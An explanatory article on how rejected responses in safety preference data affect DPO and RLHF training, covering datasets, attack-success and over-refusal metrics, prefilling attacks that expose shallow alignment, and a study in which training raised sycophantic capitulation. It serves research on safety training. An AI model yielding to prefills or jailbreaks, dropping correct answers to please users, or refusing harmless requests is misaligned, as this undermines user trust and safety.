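# How the Content of Rejected Responses Shapes Safety Preference Training

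## Safety preference data and how its effects are measured

Safety preference training is one of the last stages in training a chatbot. Developers collect prompts, many of them requests for something harmful, and pair each with two answers. They label the better answer the chosen response and the worse one the rejected response, then adjust the model to make the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one. A rejected response can be a full set of harmful instructions, a harmful answer worded to seem cautious, a rude refusal, or an unnecessary refusal. It can come from the model being trained or from another source. The model learns from the difference between the two answers, so the content of the rejected one affects what it learns.

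### Tokens, responses and preference pairs

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the part of the answer written so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one token using those probabilities, adds it to the answer and repeats the step. The probability of a whole response $y$, with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$, to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product:

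$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

For each prompt, the model has a response distribution, in which a few of the many possible answers are likely and most are very unlikely. Training shifts probability among these answers. A harmful answer that has become rare is still in the distribution, and an attacker can try to elicit it.

Supervised fine-tuning, the usual first step after a model has learned from bulk text, raises the probability of example answers token by token. It includes no examples of what to avoid, so preference data adds them. *Constitutional AI* (2022), from the AI company Anthropic, describes the basic unit of this data, a preference pair, as a prompt, two model-generated responses, and a crowdworker's label for the more helpful or more harmless response.

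There are two main routes from a collection of pairs to a trained model. The older one is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers first train a separate reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and outputs a number $r$. They fit it so that the gap between the two numbers predicts which answer people prefer:

$$P(\text{chosen preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})}}$$

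The chatbot then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) used this method. The newer method, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the reward model and trains the chatbot directly on the pairs, using a frozen copy of the chatbot, called the reference model, as a baseline.

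When preference data is used to train a reward model, the wording of a rejected response affects the chatbot only through that model's scores. DPO acts directly on the probability of the rejected tokens, so it is the more natural setting for studying their effects.

### One chosen answer, several possible rejected ones

Suppose a user wants to get into a neighbour's locked shed unnoticed. The table shows three rejected answers that a developer could pair with the same chosen answer, and a fourth that needs a different prompt.

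| Prompt | Chosen response | Rejected response | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to get into a neighbour's shed unnoticed | Declines, explains why, suggests talking to the neighbour | Working instructions for forcing the lock | Openly harmful |
| Same | Same | A warning about the law, then the same method presented as a way to test a lock | Subtly harmful |
| Same | Same | "I can't help with that." | Curt refusal |
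| How to get into one's own shed after losing the key | Suggests a spare key or a locksmith | "I can't help with breaking into buildings." | Needless refusal |

The label "rejected" means only that a response is worse than the alternative, and neither of the refusals in the rejected column is unsafe.

### Where the pairs come from

HH-RLHF is one of three public datasets that recur in this research. To build it, Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers chat with a model and try to provoke harmful answers, a practice called red-teaming. At each turn, the workers saw two replies, mostly from models with 52 billion parameters, and picked the more harmful one. That reply became the rejected response, and the conversation continued from it. The core set has 42,000 harmlessness comparisons. A typical conversation supplied about four, so later pairs often follow earlier harmful replies. Workers decided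 for themselves what counted as harmful. On a sample of about 320 comparisons, covering both helpfulness and harmlessness, Anthropic's researchers agreed with them only about 63 percent of the time.

*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used only the opening questions of red-team dialogues, including dialogues from the 38,961 attacks released with *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022). Alpaca-7B, a small model with weak safety behaviour, answered each question several times. Annotators first marked each answer safe or unsafe across 14 categories of harm, then ranked the answers to each question once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. A detailed drug recipe can therefore be the chosen response for helpfulness and the rejected response for harmlessness. In the larger release, annotators marked 55 percent of question-answer pairs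 unsafe. They agreed on the safety label 82 percent of the time but on the harmlessness ranking only 61 percent, which suggests that people find it much easier to recognise a harmful answer than to judge which of two answers is less harmful.

Models also wrote most of the prompts in the third dataset, *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024). The researchers generated 64 percent of them with a 70-billion-parameter version of Alpaca and another 14 percent with an uncensored model, asking for variants from minor to severe harm. Smaller Alpaca models wrote the answers. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, list the 70-billion-parameter model among the answering models, but according to the dataset's own paper, it wrote prompts. People and AI systems together labelled each answer for 19 harm categories and three severity levels. The pairs of answers carry either separate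 preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness or a single preference that trades one off against the other.

The chosen answers in safety preference data can themselves be harmful. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, read about 4,200 chosen answers from the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF and found only 11.8 percent acceptable, meaning that the model declined for safety reasons or explained the problem. Another 44.5 percent were harmless only because the model had failed, for instance by repeating the question or producing nonsense. The remaining 43.7 percent were harmful and were chosen because the alternative was worse. The two answers in a pair can also differ only slightly. When Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Negating Negatives*, had GPT-4 compare the pairs in HH-RLHF and PKU's safety data, the chosen answer won only 54 to 56 percent of the time.

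*Suan* (2026) reformats PKU-SafeRLHF so that every pair has one flag for whether the chosen answer is safe and another for whether the rejected answer is safe. Some rejected answers are safe, and these flags help researchers avoid treating them as examples of harm.

### Four choices about the rejected answer

Anyone who builds preference pairs has to decide how similar the rejected response should be to the chosen one. If the chosen response politely refuses to explain how to force a lock, a rejected response that gives the instructions makes a crude contrast, while one that refuses but reveals a useful detail makes a subtle contrast. They also have to decide where the rejected response comes from. A response sampled from the model being trained is on-policy, and any other response, whether written by a person or another model, is off-policy. Some rejected responses are elicited, meaning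 researchers deliberately induced a model to write something harmful so they could train against it.

The rejected answer can comply with the request or refuse it, and the table above includes examples of both. It can follow a single message, as in BeaverTails, or a longer conversation, as in much of HH-RLHF.

### Measuring resistance to attack

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test prompts that get a harmful answer, as decided by a specified judge. Researchers often first disguise the prompts with a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safety training.

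The choice of prompts already affects the result. AdvBench, a popular set, has 520 prompts written by a language model, and Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, point out that 24 of them request bomb-making instructions. HEx-PHI has 330 harmful instructions. StrongREJECT, the benchmark that Souly and colleagues built in response to such problems, has 313 prompts that leading models refused and that have checkable answers. It also replaces the yes-or-no verdict with a score:

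$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

Here "refused" is 0 or 1, and the other two terms are ratings rescaled to between 0 and 1. A refusal scores zero, as does a compliant answer that is neither specific nor convincing.

Attack success rate (ASR) also depends on the score at which an attack counts as successful. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rate responses to 100 AdvBench prompts on a scale of 1 to 5 and counted only a 5 as a success. Counting 4s as well could give a higher ASR for the same responses.

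The simplest way to judge an attack is a keyword search, which counts the attack as a success if the response lacks phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, calls this a weak proxy, since a response can avoid every stock refusal and still contain nothing useful. Souly and colleagues compared automated scores with human ratings of 1,361 responses on a scale from 0 to 1. Keyword matching overstated harm by 0.48 on average, and their own rubric overstated it by 0.01. Preference training can introduce another error. If the rejected answers are curt refusals with a stock opening, training may change how the model words its refusals, and a keyword search would count this as a change in safety.

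Judges built from language models do better, but they also disagree, partly over what counts as harm. StrongREJECT measures whether an answer helps with the request, while classifiers such as Llama Guard check the text against a list of harm categories, so a hateful tirade that ignores the question can score low on StrongREJECT and still be flagged by Llama Guard. Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026), in *Do Encoders Suffice?*, ran seven judges on about 563,000 responses and got a Fleiss' kappa of 0.23, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

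Even with the definition fixed, results depend on the judge model. *MUSE* (2026) gave GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 the same judging instructions for 190 conversation turns. GPT-4o labelled 12.1 percent of the turns as compliance, and GPT-5.2 labelled 4.7 percent. Two papers could therefore report ASRs that differ by more than a factor of two even if the models they test behave identically.

Studies disagree about how accurately automated judges detect harmful responses. Mu found that the StrongREJECT rubric matched human labels on 89.5 percent of one set of 400 responses, and HarmBench, a purpose-trained classifier, on 88.3 percent. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) audited judges using 6,642 human labels and found them only slightly better than chance on average. But people labelled only responses that a StrongREJECT judge had already flagged as harmful. That excludes the plain refusals that any judge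 gets right, so the result applies to hard cases and probably understates accuracy on an ordinary test.

### Measuring over-refusal

A model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero and is useless. Tests of over-refusal therefore use harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) has 250 handwritten prompts of this kind, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (a running computer program), along with 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. The choice of judge matters here too. Human annotators found that Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully or partly refused about 60 percent of the safe prompts, while keyword matching put the figure at 48 percent and GPT-4 put it at 36 percent. Keyword matching can also mistake an answer for a refusal, as it did when GPT-4 began its advice on disposing of a dead pet with "I'm sorry to hear about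 your hamster".

In *OR-Bench*, Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) report that XSTest has become too easy for newer models. They had a model write harmful prompts and rewrite them into safe ones that still looked suspicious, then filtered the results by a majority vote of three other models. This gave 80,000 prompts, plus a separate set of 600 toxic ones. About 1,000 of the safe prompts form a hard subset that several leading models had refused, so the refusal rate on that subset is useful for comparing models but is a poor measure of how often ordinary users are refused. Across 32 models, the rank correlation between refusing toxic prompts and refusing safe ones was 0.89, so an improvement in ASR is hard to interpret without an over-refusal figure.

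Cui and colleagues compared keyword matching with GPT-4 on two models and found differences of 2.4 and 1.2 percentage points, far smaller than in the Llama 2 case. Keyword matching seems to work tolerably well when a model refuses in predictable words.

### Prefilling as a test of depth

Neither measure shows how far into an answer the protection reaches. Researchers test this with prefilling, in which they start the model's response with the first $k$ tokens of a harmful answer and check whether the model stops or continues. Repeating the test with larger values of $k$ gives a curve of refusal against depth. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) uses the term "shallow alignment" for safety training that changes the output distribution mainly over the first few tokens. Prefilling is the most direct way to test for it.

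*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) tests prefills of up to 2,500 tokens and reports that a model with training meant to deepen its safety still refused only about 40 percent of the time after a harmful prefill of 500 tokens. *ShallowDefend* (2026) forces the model to commit to a refusal and then inserts harmful text. Protection weakened in every model as the inserted text grew longer, though more slowly in a trained Llama model than in Qwen3. This attack falls outside that paper's threat model, which assumes attackers control only the user's messages. Prefilling results are better for measuring where in a response the protection lies than for predicting how often users will break it.

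### Changing one side of a pair

The obvious way to test the effect of rejected answers is to swap them, keep the prompts and chosen answers the same, and retrain, but this changes several things at once. If "I can't help with that" replaces the lock-forcing instructions in the table, the rejected answer shrinks from perhaps a page to one line, its tone changes, and the pair now contrasts two refusals. Any of these differences could explain a change in ASR.

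Wang and colleagues compared pairs in which the model under training had written both answers with pairs in which GPT-4o had written the chosen one. In the GPT-4o pairs, a simple linear classifier separated chosen from rejected answers by a wide margin, and the DPO training loss dropped to almost zero within a few steps. They take this as a sign that the model had learned surface style instead of safety. A rejected answer from an outside source could have the same effect. Researchers can partly control for this by matching answers for length and style, but changing either answer still changes the contrast between them.

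## How a rejected response changes the model

### The DPO loss and its gradient

DPO tracks how far training has moved each response away from the reference model. For a prompt $x$ with chosen response $y_c$ and rejected response $y_r$, it uses two log-ratios:

$$a_c = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)}, \qquad a_r = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}$$

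Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\theta$ stands for its parameters and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model. A log-ratio of 0 means the response is exactly as likely as before training. At 1 it has become about 2.7 times more likely, and at −1 about 2.7 times less likely. The margin $m$ is the scaled difference between the two, and the loss depends only on the margin:

$$m = \beta\,(a_c - a_r), \qquad L = -\log \sigma(m), \qquad \sigma(m) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}$$

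The function $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped curve that turns a gap in reward scores into a predicted preference. The constant $\beta$ sets how far the probabilities must move to produce a given margin. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers often choose a value between 0.03 and 0.1. At 0.1, the two log-ratios must differ by 40 to produce a margin of 4.

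The gradient follows from the chain rule. The slope of the loss with respect to the margin is $-\sigma(-m)$. The reference model is frozen, so only the $\pi_\theta$ terms in the margin change with the parameters. Multiplying the two parts gives

$$\nabla_\theta L = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)\big]$$

Training moves the parameters against this gradient, so each step pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected one down. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ weights the whole pair. It is 0.5 at the start, when the margin is 0, and falls to about 0.12 at a margin of 2 and 0.018 at a margin of 4, so a pair that the model quickly learns to separate soon has almost no influence.

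The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. The rejected term therefore lowers the probability of every token in the rejected answer, given the text before it, including harmless connecting words. A page of instructions for forcing a lock contributes many more tokens than a one-line refusal.

### A low loss can hide a less likely chosen answer

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, the chosen log-ratio is −5 and the rejected log-ratio is −45. The margin is $0.1 \times (-5 + 45) = 4$, so the loss is only about 0.018, even though the chosen answer has become about 148 ($e^5$) times less likely than before training. A model with log-ratios of +5 and −35 would have the same margin and loss, but its chosen answer would be about 148 times more likely.

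The loss depends on the chosen response's probability relative to the rejected one's, so training can make both less likely. A fall in the chosen response's probability is called likelihood displacement. Because the probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1, other responses must become more likely when both fall, but the loss doesn't determine which ones. If the chosen response refuses to explain how to force a lock, the lost probability might go to a differently worded refusal or to a different set of instructions for forcing it. The loss on that pair is the same either way, which is why likelihood displacement can be dangerous in refusal training.

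*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) warns that when a model's habit of complying is strong and the dataset is small, the training margin and accuracy can look excellent while behaviour does not change at all. The paper describes a small Portuguese-language model whose developers tried DPO three times, with pairs from an existing dataset, from the model itself and from a third party. None of the attempts stopped the model complying with harmful requests.

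### Why the rejected response can dominate

Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, argue that DPO is lopsided. If training drives the probability of the rejected response towards zero, the margin grows without limit, whatever happens to the chosen response. They also take the slope of the loss with respect to the rejected probability itself, which has the size

$$\frac{\beta\,\sigma(-m)}{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}$$

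This grows without bound as the denominator approaches zero. The weight $\sigma(-m)$ also shrinks, but only roughly as fast as $\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)^{\beta}$, which is far too slow to compensate when $\beta = 0.1$.

This argument needs a qualification because training adjusts parameters, and the parameter gradient above has no such division. Its chosen and rejected terms have the same coefficient, so any imbalance in an update must come from the sizes of the two log-probability gradients. These sizes tend to differ because a token the model predicts with near certainty produces almost no gradient, while an unlikely token produces a large one. Rejected tokens become less likely as training goes on, so they keep producing large gradients as long as the pair has any weight.

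Cho and colleagues' remedy, bounded DPO, replaces the rejected probability in the loss with a mixture:

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(y_r \mid x) = \lambda\,\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x) + (1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)$$

The mixture can never fall below $(1-\lambda)$ times the reference probability, however rare the rejected response becomes. This floor also limits how far the probability of the chosen response can fall. If the loss on a single pair never rises, the ratio of the chosen probability to the mixture never drops below its starting value. Since the mixture keeps at least $(1-\lambda)$ of its starting value, the chosen probability does too. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the chosen response keeps at least half its original probability, so the 148-fold fall in the example above could not happen.

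Cho and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters for 100 passes over 1 percent of UltraFeedback, a public set of prompts with AI-scored responses. Under DPO, both the chosen and rejected responses became less likely, so probability moved to responses outside the data. The bounded loss made the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely. On IFEval, a test of following checkable instructions, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 74.3 when trained with the bounded loss and 72.7 with DPO. These are single runs, and the tests cover instruction following and school mathematics but not refusals or jailbreaks.

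The bound could be a drawback in safety training. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and the same weight on the pair, the push against a rejected response is half as strong as in DPO at first, and one eleventh as strong once the response is ten times less likely than under the reference model. This weakening suits a dataset of mediocre answers, but a harmful answer that is only ten times less likely than before may still be easy for an attacker to elicit.

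### Gradient entanglement

An earlier explanation concerns the relation between the two responses. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, call it gradient entanglement. Write $g_c$ and $g_r$ for the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities. After one small training step, the log-probabilities change by approximately

$$\Delta_c \approx C\,\big(\lVert g_c\rVert^2 - \langle g_c, g_r\rangle\big), \qquad \Delta_r \approx C\,\big(\langle g_c, g_r\rangle - \lVert g_r\rVert^2\big)$$

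where $C$ is a positive number that combines the step size, $\beta$ and the weight on the pair. The inner product $\langle g_c, g_r\rangle$ is large when the parameter changes that make one response more likely also make the other more likely. If it is smaller than both squared lengths, the chosen response rises and the rejected one falls, as intended. If it lies between them, the two responses move in the same direction.

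For instance, suppose the chosen gradient has a squared length of 1, the rejected gradient has a squared length of 4, and their inner product is 1.5. The chosen log-probability then changes by $-0.5C$ and the rejected one by $-2.5C$, so both fall while the margin grows. Yuan and colleagues often found that the rejected gradient was longer, which produces this pattern. If the chosen gradient is longer, both log-probabilities can rise instead. When they trained on pairs of summaries, the two log-probabilities tended to rise together in Mistral 7B and fall together in Llama-3 8B. A joint rise is more alarming for safety because a harmful rejected answer can become more likely while the loss improves.

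Entanglement gets worse when the chosen and rejected responses share wording. Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-2 small, an early, very small language model, to label the sentiment of short messages. When the responses were single words, "Positive" against "Negative", the chosen response became more likely. When both responses continued with the same words after the label, the chosen response became less likely, and a longer shared ending made the fall steeper. The two label words had opposed gradients, while the identical words around them had nearly parallel ones. However, the inequalities did not predict the fall, and Yuan and colleagues suggest that the one-step approximation was too loose. The theory seems safer for understanding which pairs are risky than for forecasting the result of a particular run.

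A safe answer and a subtly harmful version of it share much more text than a refusal and a set of burglary instructions do, so training is more likely to shift their probabilities in the same direction. This is a drawback of using rejected responses that closely resemble the chosen ones.

### Reweighting the two responses

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, start from a different imbalance: the model may "comprehend" one response in a pair better than the other. They measure comprehension by mutual information, which is how much the prompt reduces the model's uncertainty about a response:

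$$I(x,y) = H(y) - H(y \mid x)$$

$H(y)$ is the model's average uncertainty about the next token when it does not see the prompt, and $H(y \mid x)$ is the same average when it does. Calling the difference "comprehension" overstates it, because it measures how predictable the text is and is only weak evidence of whether the model understands why an answer is harmful.

They computed this quantity for 20,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, half with safe prompts and half with unsafe ones. It tended to be higher for the chosen, safe answer on unsafe prompts and for the rejected answer on safe prompts. They then split the data at the median gap and trained with ordinary DPO on each half. The half with larger gaps produced larger training margins but a less safe model. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, the half with smaller gaps did better by 1.28 points on the StrongREJECT prompts and by 4 points on the unsafe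 prompts in XSTest. However, the halves may also have differed in other ways, such as the length or style of the answers.

Balanced DPO multiplies the two log-ratios by separate weights:

$$\lambda_c = \frac{2\,I(x,y_r)^{\alpha}}{I(x,y_c)^{\alpha} + I(x,y_r)^{\alpha}}, \qquad \lambda_r = \frac{2\,I(x,y_c)^{\alpha}}{I(x,y_c)^{\alpha} + I(x,y_r)^{\alpha}}$$

The weights add up to 2, and the better-understood response gets the smaller one. Zhao and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1.5, so if a refusal has twice the mutual information of the harmful answer, the refusal gets a weight of about 0.52 and the harmful answer about 1.48. On a typical unsafe prompt, the method therefore pushes harder against the rejected response than DPO does, whereas Cho and colleagues' bound weakens that push. A further scaling factor restores the overall strength of the update to its level under DPO.

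The safety results favour the method. For each model, the table gives the share of StrongREJECT's harmful prompts that got a safe response. Zhao and colleagues sent the prompts without jailbreaks and had a Qwen3 model judge the responses, so these figures are not StrongREJECT's own 0-to-1 rubric scores.

| Model | Before training | DPO | Balanced DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 80.5% | 84.0% | 92.0% |
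| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 47.1% | 70.3% | 73.5% |
| Vicuna-7B-v1.5 | 67.5% | 78.9% | 85.6% |

It is less clear how much of this comes from balancing. On the Qwen model, the balancing weights alone raised the DPO score from 84.0 to 85.3 percent, the scaling factor alone raised it to 86.6 percent, and both together raised it to 92.0 percent. One of the jailbreak tests used 50 prompts, so the Qwen model's improvement on it from 76 to 80 percent amounts to two prompts. Zhao and colleagues also left out the harmless half of XSTest, so some of the gain could have come with more over-refusal.

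### The case for the chosen response

These methods all treat the rejected response as something that needs careful handling. Pan and colleagues argue that it usually matters much less than the chosen one. Their theory begins with the distribution that minimises the DPO loss when chosen and rejected responses are drawn independently:

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_c(y \mid x)}{\pi_r(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

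Here $\pi_c$ and $\pi_r$ are the distributions of chosen and rejected responses in the dataset. The effect on the model depends on the ratio $\pi_c/\pi_r$. If a response is rare among the chosen answers, this ratio will be low for many choices of $\pi_r$. Two sets of rejected answers that differ only in such responses can therefore produce similar models.

That reasoning works less well for safety. Harmful answers lie where good chosen answers are rare, and the formula does not determine what happens to a harmful answer that appears in neither distribution. Pan and colleagues prove that, in an idealised setting, DPO does not change the probability of a high-quality answer that the dataset does not cover. The same would hold for an uncovered harmful answer. Real networks share parameters across responses, so training also changes the probabilities of answers outside the data, but the loss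 does not control whether they rise or fall.

A second theorem applies when the chosen answers stay fixed and the model keeps generating new rejected answers as it trains. For small $\beta$, DPO then approximates supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers, plus a penalty for drifting from the reference model. The rejected terms largely cancel because the gradient of the log-probability, averaged over a model's own samples, is zero. In safety training, they often don't cancel in the same way, because developers pick out the harmful samples to use as rejected answers.

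The researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from the open Tülu 3 project. A reward model sorted five responses to each prompt into quality tiers. The main measure was AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge model compares a model's answers with those of a reference system.

| What varied | Open Assistant 2 prompts | UltraFeedback prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected quality, with the best answer always chosen | 19.2 to 20.9 | 33.6 to 36.5 |
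| Chosen quality, with the worst answer always rejected | 15.2 to 20.9 | 25.8 to 36.5 |

Changing the chosen answer had more than three times the effect of changing the rejected one. In a tighter comparison with identical chosen answers, using worse rejected answers to widen the gap between the two added only 0.8 to 1.4 points.

None of the tasks measures safety, and none includes a refusal test or a jailbreak. The other benchmarks test general knowledge, instruction following, school mathematics and, in TruthfulQA, whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The rejected answers were all attempts to help that differed only in quality, with no contrast between a refusal and harmful compliance. The result is good evidence that making a poor answer even worse adds little, but it does not show whether a developer should use harmful instructions or a needless refusal as the rejected response.

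### Learning mainly from harmful answers

Duan and colleagues take nearly the opposite position, and they do test safety. Since the human-chosen answers in safety datasets are often harmful themselves, they drop those answers and keep only the human-labelled rejected ones. Simply making the rejected answers less likely can ruin a model, so their method, distributional dispreference optimization (D2O), needs something on the other side. It uses the model's own samples:

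$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)} - \alpha \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

The $K$ samples $y_i$ replace the single chosen answer, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the rejected term. With $K = 11$, the other samples dilute the influence of a single bad one. Most of the samples were generated before training, with prompts that included moral instructions, so they were safer than the model's ordinary output.

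Duan and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B on about 14,000 prompts from PKU's safety data and scored the outputs with a reward model that gives lower scores to less harmful ones.

| Training | Chosen side | Harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1.36 |
| Rejected half of the DPO loss | None | −0.91 |
| DPO | Human-labelled answers | −1.02 |
| DPO | Model's own samples, with moral instructions | −2.97 |
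| D2O | Average over the same kind of samples | −4.27 |
| D2O without the moral instructions | Average over ordinary samples | 1.09 |

Every row used in training had a human-labelled rejected answer. Training without any chosen answers moved the score almost as far as ordinary DPO did, so in this dataset the human-chosen answers added very little to the effect of the rejected ones. This is probably the strongest evidence here that rejected answers matter.

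But the rest of the table supports Pan and colleagues. Better chosen answers took DPO from −1.02 to −2.97, and removing the moral instructions eliminated nearly all of D2O's benefit, even though the rejected answers had not changed. The comparison is imperfect because the sets with self-generated answers had about six times as many responses as the ordinary pairs. Duan and colleagues themselves conclude that human-labelled negatives matter more, based partly on a comparison with pairs that GPT-3.5 had labelled, but those pairs differed in both the chosen and the rejected answers.

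D2O also lowered the model's helpfulness score, from Alpaca's −11.86 to −13.17, about the same as ordinary DPO. The reward model used to score harmfulness was trained on PKU's safety data, so its scores may favour models trained on similar data.

### A weak model as the source of rejected answers

If a model learns from the difference between two answers, neither answer has to be good. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a model can learn from a pair of answers that are both worse than its own, as long as one is better than the other.

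A simple experiment isolates the effect of the rejected answer. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per response. Supervised fine-tuning on answers with 3 headings lowered this to 4.4, since the model imitated them. DPO with 3 headings in both the chosen and rejected answers left the average almost unchanged at 6.1. When the rejected answer had 2 headings instead of 3, DPO raised the average to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading.

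Pan and colleagues' formula helps explain how the trained model can overshoot the chosen answers. At $\beta = 0.1$ the exponent $1/\beta$ is 10, so the formula multiplies the reference probability of a response twice as common among chosen answers as among rejected ones by $2^{10}$, or about 1,000, before rescaling.

At a larger scale, Geng and colleagues trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT to prefer answers from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model over those from a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Its average over 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 using the original Tülu 3 data, which relied on much stronger models and a GPT-4o judge. Across 21 pairs of Qwen models, results improved as the quality gap widened, up to about 0.55 on a five-point scale, and then levelled off. The rejected answer has to be different enough to give training a direction, but making it worse beyond that point achieves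 little. This partly reconciles Geng and colleagues' results with those of Pan and colleagues, whose datasets may mostly have had enough contrast already.

Safety did not follow the same pattern. Geng and colleagues tested whether their models refused unsafe requests and whether they resisted jailbreaks. Higher scores are safer. The middle columns of the table below show how well the models that wrote the answers resisted jailbreaks.

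| Training data | Source of chosen answers | Source of rejected answers | Trained model: refusal | Trained model: jailbreak resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Tülu-3-8B-SFT) | | | 96.2 | 90.1 |
| Qwen 1.5B over 0.5B | 71.1 | 66.8 | 96.1 | 89.2 |
| Llama 3B over 1B | 80.5 | 74.4 | 96.5 | 82.0 |
| Qwen 3B over 1.5B | 57.6 | 71.1 | 96.3 | 74.7 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | Several models | Several models | 95.6 | 79.1 |

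Refusal of plain harmful requests hardly changed, but jailbreak resistance fell in every case. Geng and colleagues call the average drop slight, which seems generous given that the worst was from 90.1 to 74.7. They explain the worst case by noting that the larger Qwen model is better at most tasks but easier to jailbreak, so the training pairs favored the less safe model's responses. This is plausible but incomplete, since jailbreak resistance also fell by 8 points with the Llama pair, where the chosen responses came from the safer model. They suspect that the Tülu 3 prompts, which all the datasets share, are part of the cause.

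The developers of Olmo 3, an open family of models, adopted the idea. For one 7-billion-parameter version, about half of the preference data paired answers from Qwen3-32B with rejected answers from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. The reasoning versions, Olmo 3 Think, were also trained on high-contrast pairs. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that their combined safety score rose during DPO from 64.8 to 65.3 in the 32-billion-parameter model and from 65.8 to 67.7 in the smaller one. Longer reinforcement learning raised the 32-billion-parameter model's score much more, from 68.8 to 83.6. The DPO gains are small, and without a version trained on different rejected answers, we can't tell what the weak model contributed.

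Rejected responses from a weak model can affect more than the quality of the trained model's answers. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) trained models on the same data and measured how often they dropped a correct answer when the user objected. The rate was about 12 percent before DPO and 35 percent after training on the Qwen pairs. When they swapped the labels, so that the small model's answers became the chosen ones, it was 0.6 percent. Across 15 trained models, the ratio of the rates in the two source models explained about three quarters of the variation. The data contained no explicit examples of the behaviour, but Qwen3-32B gives in much more often than Qwen3-0.6B, and training on their ordinary answers transferred that difference.

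Swapping labels changes both the chosen and the rejected answers, but Blank and colleagues also fine-tuned on the chosen answers alone, which produced less than half of the increase. The contrast with the rejected answers seems to account for much of the rest. This finding concerns sycophancy rather than jailbreak resistance, but it makes Geng and colleagues' account of the Qwen pair more believable. A developer who takes rejected answers from a weak model trains against all of that model's tendencies, including any safe ones.

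Even the basic recipe has come into question. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, point out that a fixed pair of source models leaves clues to the label that have nothing to do with quality. If the chosen source uses a feature such as bullet points in a share $p_c$ of its answers and the rejected source in a share $p_r$, a classifier that sees only this feature can identify the chosen answer with accuracy

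$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,\lvert p_c - p_r \rvert$$

With shares of 80 and 30 percent, the shortcut would be right 75 percent of the time, and collecting more pairs would not help. When Curci and colleagues trained OLMo2-1B-SFT on data from many models, its average benchmark score rose by 4.8 points. With data from single pairs of models, the score fell by 0.14 points on average, even though training margins were higher. Drawing on more models recovered part of the loss in most cases. They did not test safety, but the same shortcut is available whenever all the refusals in a dataset come from one model and all the harmful answers come from another.

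### When the pairs train a reward model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the rejected response affects the chatbot only through the reward model's scores. The reward model's loss has the same form as DPO's, with the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's score as the margin. As in DPO, the loss depends only on this difference, but that is less of a problem here because adding the same constant to every score for a prompt does not change which responses score higher.

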